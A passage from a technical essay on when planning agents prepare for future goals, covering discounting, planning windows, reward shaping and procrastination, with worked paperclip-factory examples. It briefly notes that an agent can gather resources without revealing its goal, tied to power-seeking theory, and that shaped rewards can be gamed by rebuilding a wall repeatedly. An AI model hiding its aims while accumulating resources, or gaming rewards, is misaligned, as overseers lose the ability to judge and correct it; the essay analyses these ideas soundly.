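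where C and a are positive constants that don't depend on T. The first term covers the approach from the starting position and the second the departure towards the final goal. If a is 0.2 per day, each term has fallen to about 2% of its largest value at a distance of 20 days from its own end of the journey. Extending the horizon from 100 days to 1,000 lengthens the middle but doesn't lengthen the departure. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* proves a result of this kind for the agent's actions and for Pontryagin's prices as well as for the path itself. Researchers have also studied cases with random disturbances and cases in which the best long-run path is a repeating cycle, as the references in the survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) show.

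### General and specific preparation

General preparation means gathering resources that are useful for many goals, and specific preparation means converting them to serve one. For example, an agent that wants paperclips prepares generally by copying versatile machines, and specifically by fitting them with tools that make only paperclips. Growth is a reason to start general preparation early and specific preparation late, because converting a machine too soon loses the growth it could still have provided.

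Suppose the workshop's machines can't make paperclips until the agent has spent 20 days retooling them, and that they can't copy themselves during or after retooling. The agent should then start retooling on day

T − L − τ

where L is the 20 days. Without discounting, this is day 70. The agent copies machines until day 70, retools them until day 90 and makes about 11,000 paperclips in the last ten days. Retooling on day 0 would have given it only 80. With r = 0.05, it starts retooling around day 66. The lead time moves the specific preparation earlier by exactly 20 days and leaves the period of use unchanged.

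For the first 70 days, an agent that wanted staples and needed the same time to retool would behave the same way. An agent may therefore prepare from the first day without revealing what it is preparing for. Its behaviour does show that it discounts the future at a lower rate than its resources grow, and that it cares about a time far enough away for growth to be worthwhile. The case for instrumental convergence on gathering resources rests on similar reasoning, and a later section covers the theorems about power-seeking intended to make it exact.

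General preparation can also benefit a goal that the agent doesn't have. The cup-maker, which loses its goal on day 100, had no reason to build a paperclip factory. But if it owned the workshop, and the machines could make cups or paperclips without retooling, it would copy them until day 90 to make more cups. The paperclip-maker would then inherit 8,100 times the original capacity.

Agents do not always behave alike early on. An agent that discounts future reward at 0.11 a day never invests in the workshop, whatever its goal. An agent whose satisfaction levels off each day, like Samuelson's spender, shows some of its tastes from the start. Some goals, such as leaving a forest untouched, conflict with gathering resources at all.

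### Gathering early and spending late on a cosmic scale

The most extreme proposal of this kind concerns extraterrestrial civilisations. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that humans see no aliens because advanced civilisations have already gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer counterpart of hibernation.

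Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Computers can avoid most erasures, but correcting errors always requires some. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will reach its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. At that rate, the mass-energy of the Earth would support more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would now.

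The expansion of the universe, however, carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out earlier can collect more matter. It should therefore expand quickly, then settle down and save its energy. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, which makes this early expansion a form of general preparation. They also assume that civilisations can coordinate well enough to stop their members from using the saved energy early.

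As in the workshop, waiting is worthwhile only if the resource grows faster than the agent discounts. A gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is an average growth rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, so a civilisation that discounted at even a billionth per year would prefer to spend its energy now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would face few dangers and so would have little reason to discount. They add that it could suspend itself so that the wait seemed to take no time. Suspension helps only if the civilisation discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time.

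The wait ends because the temperature eventually stops falling. Without that limit, the civilisation might postpone spending for ever, a problem discussed in a later section. Starting a little early would bring little benefit, because when the value of energy grows exponentially, most of the gain comes near the end, as it does in the workshop.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a serious objection to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that a civilisation doesn't have to release the disorder from its erasures into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold gas, which can absorb more disorder until the temperatures even out. The civilisation can erase one bit of error for each bit of this order it uses up, whatever the temperature of space, and doing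 so now doesn't reduce the number of erasures it can make later.

Bennett and colleagues do describe a situation in which waiting would pay. Suppose that all accessible matter has reached a single temperature and the only remaining source of work is the difference between that temperature and the colder background. If the matter is x times as hot as the background, the number of possible erasures is proportional to

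x − 1 − ln x

For x = 2 this is about 0.31, and for x = 1,000 it is about 992. A civilisation that waited for the background to cool that far would get more than 3,000 times as many erasures as one that used the difference immediately. An impatient civilisation couldn't make up the loss by exploiting each small drop in temperature, because the gain from each drop scales with the square of its size.

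But they argue that even then, the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new cold reservoir, so it wouldn't need to wait until it controlled all the matter it could reach. They admit that their model leaves out features of an expanding universe that might undermine both their argument and the original one. Still, their central point about erasures seems right, and it removes the main reason for saving energy today.

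The objection doesn't weaken the reasons for gathering resources early. Bennett and colleagues think the falling temperature even strengthens them, because a civilisation could use otherwise worthless matter to build more containers. But the objection does affect when to use the resources. If a bit of order allows the same number of erasures now as in a trillion years, a civilisation that doesn't discount the future has no reason to prefer either date, and even the slightest discounting favours using it now.

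## How far ahead the agent looks

The agent in the workshop could spend 90 days copying machines because it knew from the start what the last ten days would be worth. Many planners don't look that far ahead. A chess program examines a limited number of moves, and a company may plan its production a few months at a time. Such an agent may not prepare for something it wants if that comes after the period it considers, as with the baker who considered nothing after five in the morning.

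An agent with a fixed end date, such as day 200, considers a shorter period each day. An agent with a rolling window always considers the same number of days, so a 30-day window covers days 0 to 29 on day 0 and days 50 to 79 on day 50. An exponential discounter may have no cut-off.

### A rolling window in the factory example

Suppose the agent has the production goal, doesn't discount, and has a window of H days, including today. Each morning it finds the best plan for the days in its window and carries out only the first day of that plan. If starting later looks just as good as starting now, it waits.

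On day 80, a 23-day window covers days 80 to 102. If the agent starts building, it gives up 100 cups and gains three days of production, or 150 paperclips, so it builds. On day 79, the window included only two of those days, and 100 paperclips would only have offset the lost cups.

With a 22-day window, starting to build on day 80 breaks even. Starting on day 81 gives a net gain in cups, because one of the 20 building days then falls on day 100, when cups no longer count. With a 21-day window, the agent never sees more than one day of production, so it waits until building means giving up fewer than 50 cups. Building breaks even on day 90, and the agent starts on day 91.

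If the agent looks 20 days ahead or less, a factory begun today always makes its first paperclip after that window closes. The agent therefore expects no gain from building one and never does, even from day 100 on, when building would not reduce the number of cups that count.

| Window, counting today | Start | Cups that count | Paperclips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days or more | day 80 | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
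| 22 days | day 81 (breaks even on day 80) | 905 | 4,950 | 5,855 |
| 21 days | day 91 (breaks even on day 90) | 955 | 4,450 | 5,405 |
| 20 days or fewer | never | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the window from 20 days to 21 adds more than 4,000 to the total, while lengthening it from 23 days to 200 adds nothing. In general, the agent must see beyond the lead time, and far enough beyond it for the visible payoff to exceed the cost:

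H > L + C/b

C is the total number of cups the agent gives up to build, and b is the value of a day's output. If the agent starts on day 80 or earlier, C is 100 cups and H must be more than 22. C falls by 5 cups for each day the start is delayed past day 80, which is why the agent with the 21-day window eventually builds. If cups kept counting after day 100, C would stay at 100, and neither a 21-day nor a 22-day window would be long enough.

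An agent whose planning window is shorter than the lead time won't prepare, however large the payoff. If the factory made a million paperclips a day, an agent with a 20-day window still wouldn't build it. A larger payoff can, however, make a steeply discounting agent start earlier. The agent with γ = 0.85, which waited until day 100, would start on day 80 if the factory made 130 paperclips a day.

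A fixed end date can also stop an agent from preparing, even if the date is far off. An agent that ignores everything after day 101 looks 102 days ahead on day 0, but it never builds because it counts at most two days of production. The agent with the 23-day window looks much less far ahead on day 0, yet it builds on day 80. Whether an agent prepares depends on how much of the payoff falls within its horizon on the day it has to start.

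The workshop from the previous section has a similar threshold, because copying machines pays off only if the new capacity will be in use for more than ten days. An agent with a window of ten days or less never copies a machine and makes 100 paperclips in 100 days. With a slightly longer window, it copies machines until day 90 and makes 81,000. (If paperclips had no final date, this agent would go on copying for ever, and a later section explains why some agents put things off again and again.)

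### The effective horizon

A discounting agent has no last day, so its foresight needs a different measure. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, writes γ_k for the weight of step k and Γ_k for the sum of the weights from step k onwards. The effective horizon at step k is then the smallest h for which

Γ_(k+h) ≤ ½Γ_k

It is the time after which half of the remaining weight is left. The formulas in the next table are Hutter's, and the last three columns give their values at particular steps, without rounding up to whole steps.

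| Discounting | Weight of step k | Effective horizon | At step 10 | At step 100 | At step 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, ending at m = 200 | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 95.5 | 50.5 | 5.5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | γ^k | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 10 | 100 | 190 |
| Power, ε = 0.5 | k^(−1−ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | 30 | 300 | 570 |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | 100 | 10,000 | 36,100 |

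With a fixed end date, the effective horizon shrinks as the end approaches. With geometric discounting, it stays the same throughout the agent's life. With power discounting, a close relative of quadratic discounting, it grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and suggests that people of age k perhaps don't usually plan more than about k years ahead. The agent is also time-consistent, because the weight given to each step of its life never changes.

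Power discounting can lead a young agent to miss a deadline that it would meet when older. Suppose an agent with quadratic weights is created on day 0, and paperclips start to count on day 20 instead of day 100. To be ready in time, it would have to start building on its first day. But it gives that day a weight of 1/2 and day 20 a weight of only 1/462, so 5 cups now are worth more to it than 50 paperclips then, and it waits until day 8. With the original deadline of day 100, the same agent starts on day 80, when it should.

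An agent can plan for a payoff beyond its effective horizon, because half of the discount weight lies there and a large enough payoff can make up for its lower weight. With γ = 0.90 the effective horizon is only 6.6 days, but the factory agent still starts its 20-day building project on time. Hutter's remark that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't hold for every payoff.

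In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) generalises the measure by replacing one half with any fraction ε. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1%, the horizon is 90 steps. Leike proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are scaled to sum to 1, ignoring everything beyond this horizon changes the value of any plan by at most ε.

The bound applies only to the day on which the agent plans. On day 0, a factory agent with γ = 0.95 that ignored everything after 90 days would miss all 5,000 paperclips, but together they are worth only about 5.9 cups to it on that day. By day 80 they are worth about 356 cups. An agent that cuts off its plan at 90 days therefore loses little if it plans again later, but could lose a lot if it had to commit itself on day 0.

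No effective horizon is long enough for every task. A horizon of five steps is enough for noughts and crosses, as Hutter points out, but not for chess.

### When looking further stops mattering

In the factory example, looking 200 days ahead is no better than looking 23 days ahead. Results of this kind have a long history in production planning. Wagner and Whitin (1958), in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, studied a firm that has to meet a known demand in every period. The firm pays a fixed cost for each order and a storage cost for anything it orders early. They showed that the firm can sometimes settle its first orders without knowing demand in every future period.

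Suppose each order costs £50, storage costs £1 per unit per week, and demand in the first three weeks is 40, 20 and 30 units.

| Plan for three weeks | Order costs | Storage costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 90 in week 1 | £50 | £80 | £130 |
| Order 40 in week 1 and 50 in week 2 | £100 | £30 | £130 |
| Order 60 in week 1 and 30 in week 3 | £100 | £20 | £120 |
| Order every week | £150 | £0 | £150 |

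The cheapest plan has an order in week 3, so the firm can order 60 units in week 1 without knowing the demand in week 4 or any later week. Goods for later weeks cost less to store from week 3 than from week 1 or 2, so later demand can only add to the reasons for ordering in week 3. The warehouse is also empty when that order arrives, so the earlier orders don't affect what the firm should do next.

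Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, illustrates the general rule with a 50-period example. If the best plan for the first five periods alone includes an order in period 5, then the best decisions for the first four periods don't depend on demand in periods 6 to 50.

Federgruen and Tzur (1994), in *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, define a forecast horizon as a period beyond which no information can change a firm's first decisions. In the 435 test problems they generated with random costs and demands, the shortest forecast horizon usually included only two or three orders.

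Federgruen and Tzur also found that the horizon tends to be shorter when conditions vary more. In one set of problems, the median was 34 periods when the random values used to set the fixed cost of an order ranged from 475 to 525, and 19 when they ranged from 1 to 1,000. They explain that a period with an unusually low cost or high demand is likely to be a good time to order, regardless of what happens later. When conditions are steadier, many schedules are almost equally good, and distant events can determine which is best.

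Such horizons don't always exist, and they are harder to find when a firm can produce only a limited amount in each period. Federgruen and Tzur knew of no exact procedure for that case. Researchers have still applied the idea well beyond inventories. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, a bibliography, classifies over 200 papers, many of them on expanding capacity or replacing machines.

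### Moving towards a known target

In engineering, preparation is often a matter of degree, unlike building a paperclip factory, which produces nothing until it is built. For example, a driver who sees a bend coming can start to steer a little early. Preview control, a branch of control theory, deals with using advance knowledge in this way.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, study systems that follow the rule

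x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

where x_t is the state of the system, u_t is the controller's action and w_t is an outside disturbance. The controller pays a cost that rises with the square of the state's distance from zero and the square of the action. It knows the next k disturbances exactly. The model also covers moving targets, because one can measure the state from the target and treat each movement of the target as a disturbance.

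In the simplest case, A and B are both 1 and the best action is

u_t = −K(x_t + w_t + Fw_(t+1) + F²w_(t+2) + …)

with one term for each disturbance the controller knows about. F equals 1 − K and lies between 0 and 1, so each further step reduces a disturbance's influence by the same factor.

For example, a controller might move a cart along a rail. Its penalty each minute is the square of the cart's distance from the target plus the square of the distance the cart moves, with both distances in centimetres. K is then about 0.618 and F about 0.382. The target stays at 0 until minute 0, when it jumps to 100 cm. A controller that has always known about the jump moves the cart as follows.

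| Minute | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cart (cm) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 89.4 | 96.0 |

The controller's preparation has no clear starting point. Ten minutes before the jump, it has already moved the cart, but by less than a hundredth of a centimetre. It does most of its preparation in the last two minutes, so giving it earlier warning soon stops helping.

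| Minutes of warning | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,180 |
| 1 | 6,180 |
| 2 | 4,721 |
| 3 | 4,508 |
| 4 | 4,477 |
| Unlimited | 4,472 |

After the first minute of warning, each further minute saves only about 15% as much as the one before. Yu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for their whole class of systems. With k predictions, the benefit of one more is at most a constant times λ^(2k), where λ is below 1 and depends on the system. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances.

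They also work out how many predictions a controller needs to keep its total extra cost, compared with perfect foresight, below a fixed limit. This number grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With the cart's value of F, a task 100 times as long needs about 2.4 more minutes of warning. In a simulation, a controller followed a figure of eight for 200 steps with random disturbances, and its extra cost fell exponentially as it received more predictions.

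This controller gives every minute equal weight, although the fading influence of a distant target resembles discounting. It does little in advance because moving early takes the cart away from its present target, and it can still move later. A larger penalty on movement makes the influence fade more slowly. If the penalty is 100 times larger, F rises to about 0.905, and the influence of a known jump takes about seven minutes to halve instead of less than one.

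*Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to systems whose rules change over time and to a wider range of costs. It shows that a change at one moment affects the best action at another by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the time between them. But the method can't handle hard limits on states or actions, and the factory has such a limit because the agent can't do 20 days of building in a single day. The agent can't catch up later as the cart can, so the paperclips still have a decisive influence 20 days in advance.

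Both papers assume the predictions are exact. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested controllers that looked 10 to 100 steps ahead, with and without errors in their predictions. With exact predictions, the controller's error at each step fell exponentially as it looked further ahead, whereas with inexact ones it fell at first and then levelled off. Prediction errors therefore limit how much an agent can gain from looking further ahead.

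### When the reward arrives

So far, the agent has received its points for cups and paperclips on the day it made them. Suppose instead that it receives all its points D days late. If the agent discounts exponentially, this delay multiplies the value of every plan by γ^D. The plans keep the same ranking, so the start date doesn't change.

For other agents, the same delay can change the start date. If points arrive D days late, an agent with a rolling window doesn't count the results of the last D days in the window. An agent with a 23-day window would normally start on day 80, but if all its points arrive three days late, it plans as if it had a 20-day window and never builds. With power discounting, a delay can make an agent start earlier. The young agent that waited until day 8 would start on day 0 if all its points arrived 20 days late, because its weights fall less steeply later in life.

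Delaying only the points for paperclips affects an exponential discounter too. If the points arrive 30 days late, the gap between a day's preparation and its reward grows from 20 days to 50, and the threshold discount rate falls from 0.115 to 0.046. An agent with γ = 0.95, whose rate is 0.051, would then wait until day 100 to start.

Rewarding the intermediate steps can get a short-sighted agent to prepare. An agent with a 10-day window normally never builds, because building loses it 5 cups a day. If it receives 6 points for each day of construction, it gains a point a day by building, so it starts on day 0. It ends with 5,900 by the original count, as much as an agent that plans over all 200 days.

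| Points for each day of construction | 10-day window, no discounting | No window, γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never builds | starts on day 100 |
| 4 | starts on day 100 | starts on day 80 |
| 6 | starts on day 0 | starts on day 0 |
| 6, but only from day 80 on | starts on day 80 | starts on day 80 |

These rewards for building are a crude way to make an agent prepare. The agent with the 10-day window would build the factory for 6 points a day even if paperclips never counted. If it could earn points by knocking down a wall and rebuilding it, it might keep doing that and never finish the factory. The rewards can also make an agent that already planned well start too early. With γ = 0.95, it would start on day 80 without them, but with 6 points a day it starts on day 0.

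Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for progress without changing which plan is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives the agent an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an agent's whole life, the potentials cancel except for the one at the starting state. The extra reward for one step adds γΦ(s′), and the extra reward for the next step, discounted by one more factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change its starting state, so the extra rewards don't affect its choice.

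If the potential of a factory site is 6 points for each day of work already done, a finished factory has a potential of 120. With γ = 0.95, the agent receives 5.7 points for its first day of building. Once the factory is finished, the agent loses 6 points every day, because 0.95 × 120 − 120 = −6. An agent that builds early receives its points sooner but loses 6 points a day for longer. If the potential returns to zero when day 200 begins, the two effects cancel exactly, and the agent starts on day 80 as before. The agent also no longer gains from knocking down a wall, because when the potential falls it loses what it received for building the wall.

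The guarantee holds for an agent that discounts exponentially, with the same γ as in the formula, and that plans either for an endless future or up to a real end at which the potential is zero. It doesn't hold for an agent with a rolling window, because the end of the window is only the point where the agent stops looking. Over a window of H days, the extra rewards add up to

γ^H Φ(state at the end of the window) − Φ(state now)

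and the agent can influence the first term. With the same potentials and no discounting, the agent with the 10-day window expects to gain 60 points for 50 cups by building on days 0 to 9, so it starts on day 0.

That failure can be useful, because a short-sighted agent can use the potential to judge what its position will be worth when the window closes. If Φ is the true value of each position on each date, even a one-day window is long enough. The agent then compares actions by today's reward plus the value of tomorrow's position, as in the Bellman equation.

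Hutter mentions that chess programs approximate this method by searching a limited number of moves and adding an estimated value for the position they reach. Yu and colleagues prove an exact version for their controllers. If the disturbances are independent and average zero, a controller that plans only k steps ahead does as well as any controller with k predictions can, provided it adds the right cost for the state at the end of its plan.

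## Why some agents put preparation off again and again

An agent whose planning window is shorter than the lead time never prepares because it never sees the payoff. Other agents see the payoff and plan to prepare, but put off starting each time the planned day arrives. Some do this because their preferences reverse as the day gets closer. Others have steady preferences but no deadline for starting, so starting later always looks better.

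### Preferences that reverse

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, Lattimore and Hutter report, but once the 30 days have passed they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. An exponential discounter never changes its mind in this way. Economists often use hyperbolic discounting to describe people who do. It gives a reward t days away a weight of

1/(1 + κt)

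where a larger κ means steeper discounting. With κ = 0.2, waiting until tomorrow instead of today takes 17% off a reward's value, while waiting 31 days instead of 30 takes off less than 3%. This agent prefers the $110 until the $100 is less than five days away.

A simpler model singles out the present. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) credits it to the economist David Laibson. Today's rewards and costs have full weight, and those t steps away have a weight of

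βδ^t

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β lies between 0 and 1. An agent with β below 1 is present-biased. If β = 1/2 and δ = 1, everything that happens later counts half as much as it would today, however much later it happens.

Both models simplify how people say they value delayed money. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey by the economist Richard Thaler, who asked how much people would need later to make up for $15 today. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after a decade. No single exponential discount rate fits these answers, which imply rates of about 345%, 120% and 19% a year respectively. A single κ doesn't fit either, because the answers imply values of 4, 2.3 and 0.6 a year.

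An agent's preferences can reverse when its discount weights break Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time-consistency, which requires its later weights to be its original ones multiplied by a constant. The ratio between the weights of two dates then changes as time passes. With suitably sized rewards on those dates, the agent will prefer one reward at first and the other later.

If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting meets the condition, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Dates that are two and three days away today will be one and two days away tomorrow. The ratio between their weights has to stay the same, so every extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number. Weights tied to calendar dates meet the condition whatever their shape, which is why the agent with the production goal keeps to its plan. Small departures from the condition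 do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from step to step, so rounding errors alone won't make an exponential discounter procrastinate seriously.

### The factory again

Suppose the factory agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.6 per day. On day 0 it plans to start building on day 80, and on day 79 it still plans to. When it reconsiders on day 80, waiting another day would save 5 cups now and lose 50 paperclips 20 days later. With a weight of 1/13, those paperclips are worth about 3.8 cups, less than the 5 cups saved, so the agent waits.

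The agent plans only a short wait. On day 80, it values the 5 cups it would save by waiting again on day 81 at only 3.1, and the paperclips it would lose at 3.7, so it plans to start on day 81. But on day 81 those cups have full weight, and it puts off the start again. This continues until day 100, when building no longer means giving up any cups that count. The agent ends with a total of 5,000, although the plan it had on each day up to day 79 would have given it 5,900. If cups kept counting after day 100, it would never build.

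The exponential discounter with γ = 0.85 also starts on day 100, but it planned to from the beginning. An observer could tell the two apart by asking them on day 50 when they intend to start.

Present bias alone must be very strong to produce the same delay. With δ = 1, the agent waits on day 80 only if 5 is more than 50β, so β must be below 0.1. The factory's payoff is too large for a milder bias to cause this delay. Procrastination is more likely when the loss from a day's delay is small compared with the burden of a day's work.

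### Knowing about the bias

Each day, the hyperbolic factory agent wrongly expects to start the next day. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) used an example to show how much this mistake matters. A person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13.

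| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cost of waiting, to someone unaware of the bias | Cost of waiting, to someone aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | cannot wait | cannot wait |

Someone without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday. Someone who has the bias but doesn't know it keeps expecting to write it the following week, because missing next week's film seems half as bad as it will when the day comes. This person puts the report off on each of the first three Saturdays, then writes it on the fourth and misses the best film.

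Someone who knows about the bias works backwards. On the third Saturday they would wait, because half of 13 is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday therefore means writing on the fourth, and half of 13 is more than 5, so they write on the second. On the first Saturday they wait, because they know they will write on the second and half of 5 is less than 3. Knowing about the bias reduces the cost from 13 to 5, though writing on the first Saturday would have reduced it to 3.

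The same reasoning leads a self-aware factory agent to start on day 82. With κ = 0.6, it accepts a delay of one or two days but not three, because a three-day delay saves cups worth 10.4 but loses paperclips worth 11.0. It knows that if it let day 82 pass, it would next start on day 85, so it starts. On days 80 and 81 it knows it will start by day 82, so it waits. Its total is 5,810, only 90 below the best possible.

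Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, who choose in turn and weigh the future differently. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, these players have at least one equilibrium, a plan that no player would gain by departing from alone. In one of their examples, the agent can take an immediate reward that it values at 8 or begin a plan that it values at 9. It foresees that at the next step it would drop the plan for something it now values at only 5, so it takes the 8. There may be several equilibria with different payoffs, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players will follow. Lattimore and Hutter think this is another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights.

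### How expensive delay can become

The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a parcel for months. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, retell his story with a sender who must spend effort c once to post the parcel and loses x for every day it hasn't arrived. Write b for 1/β, the factor by which the sender exaggerates today's costs. Posting it today seems to cost bc, and posting it tomorrow c + x, so he waits if

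(b − 1)c > x

If c is 10, x is 4 and b is 1.5, he puts the job off every day. After 30 days he has lost 30 × 4 = 120 by waiting, compared with the 10 he would have lost by doing the job on the first day.

Kleinberg and Oren turn stories like this into a general model. They represent a task as a network in which points are stages of progress and one-way links between them each have a cost. The agent must get from the start to the goal. At each point it finds the route with the lowest total cost, counting the next link in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes one link, then calculates again from the new point. The agent is unaware of its bias, so it may set out along a route that it will soon leave.

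The model also covers abandoned preparations. Suppose a project takes 1 unit of effort and then 4 more, for a reward worth 7 units, and β is 1/2. At the start, the agent halves the later effort and the reward, so it weighs 1 + 2 = 3 against 3.5 and begins. After the first stage, the remaining effort is immediate, so it weighs the full 4 against 3.5 and gives up. It has spent effort on a preparation that it will never use, which is worse than not starting.

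Delay does the most harm when the task gets harder while the agent waits. Suppose finishing the task takes 1 unit of effort today, the effort required grows by a factor of μ each day, and waiting takes no effort. A present-biased agent that weights today's effort b times as heavily as future effort keeps waiting as long as μ is less than b. With b = 2 and μ = 1.9, finishing tomorrow always seems to take 95% of the effort of finishing today. After ten days of waiting, the task actually takes 613 times the original effort. The effort added by procrastination can therefore grow exponentially with the number of stages in the task.

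Kleinberg and Oren show that any task with such an exponential loss must contain a large version of this structure, which they call a fan. A fan is a chain of postponements with a way to finish from each point. Tang, Teng and colleagues find the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014). If a task contains no fan with k points along its chain, the agent's total effort is at most β^(2−k) times the minimum. For example, if β = 1/2 and there is no fan with five points, the agent expends at most 8 times the minimum effort. These are worst cases and give little indication of how long a typical delay lasts.

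With a fixed β, the agent in these examples either acts at once or waits until the last moment, which is implausible. Gravin and colleagues let the bias vary from day to day. In their example, the effort a student's homework takes doubles with each day of delay, as the lecture fades from memory. On any day, the student has no bias with probability 1/3 and exaggerates that day's effort threefold with probability 2/3. The student takes less than three days on average to get round to the homework. But if the deadline is 30 days away, the expected effort is still about 8,400 times the effort on the first day, because the rare long delays make the homework so much harder.

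Gravin and colleagues show that when delay doesn't make the remaining work harder, the agent's expected total effort stays within a constant factor of the minimum, provided the agent has some chance of a day with no bias. If the job keeps growing, occasional days without bias are not enough to limit the extra effort.

### An experiment with three kinds of discounting

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) studied these effects in a running program. At each step, an artificial agent could either move one step along a path that gave no points until the sixth step and then gave 1,000, or take 4 points and return to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the 4 points collected 792 points, and one that always followed the path collected 33,000.

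The agent had an accurate model of its environment, so any failure to follow the path came from its discounting or its planning. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. The experimenters detected changes of plan by comparing each action with the one the agent had planned a step earlier.

With hyperbolic discounting at κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every one of the 200 steps to take the 4 points once more and then set out along the path, but it never set out. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". At the other values of κ they tested, the agent always kept to the plan it had made the step before. This is possible because time-inconsistent weights lead to a change of plan only when the agent faces a choice where the inconsistency changes which option it prefers.

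They also tested a power discounter, which weights step t by t^(−1.01) and whose effective horizon grows with age. It took the quick reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between following the path and taking quick rewards, and eventually only followed the path. It collected 15,412 points without changing a plan.

These behaviours are instructive, but the values at which they appeared don't match the stated formulas. With exponential discounting, following the path is better than taking six quick rewards if

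1,000γ⁵ > 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

which holds for γ above about 0.36. The program took the quick reward at 0.4, where the path is worth 10.2 and the quick rewards 6.6. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which Lamont and colleagues put down to a small difference in value and an inexact search. By the formula, however, the difference is large, with 31.3 for the path and 7.9 for the quick rewards.

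| Discounting | What the program did | What exact planning with the stated formula would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | quick reward up to γ = 0.4, mixed at 0.5, path from 0.6 | path above γ ≈ 0.36 |
| Hyperbolic | quick reward up to κ = 1.8, path above | path below κ ≈ 8.1, endless postponement above |
| Power, exponent 1.01 | quick reward for about 100 steps, then increasingly the path | path from the first step |

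Under the hyperbolic formula, a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted, as Lattimore and Hutter also say, but Lamont and colleagues report that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8. At κ = 1.8, setting out at once is worth 100 and setting out one step later is worth 89, so an exact planner would not wait. At κ = 10, the values are 19.7 and 20.4, so it would postpone for ever. The discrepancy is larger for the power discounter, because an exact planner would need an exponent of about 100, not 1.01, to wait about 100 steps.

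An inexact search could explain why the program missed a reward six steps away, since it had to find the one sequence of actions that leads there. It is harder to see how an inexact search could reverse the effect of κ. The reversal may be an error in the write-up, or the program may have used a different formula. The experiment does show that a planning program can postpone a valuable task at every step while always planning to begin at the next, but its thresholds aren't reliable enough to predict when that will happen.

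### When there is no last date

An agent can also postpone for ever without any bias. In an example by Hutter, an agent can act only once, and if it acts at step k it receives

(k − 1)/k

In an example from Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits. It gets nothing at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. If the agent doesn't discount and lives for m steps, it does best to wait until step m. If it doesn't discount and lives forever, it never acts and receives nothing, though it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

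This agent's preferences never change. At every step it ranks acting at step 101 above acting at step 100, and acting at step 102 above both. No date is best, because the next one is always better. If the agent keeps moving to the better date, it never acts, which is the worst outcome.

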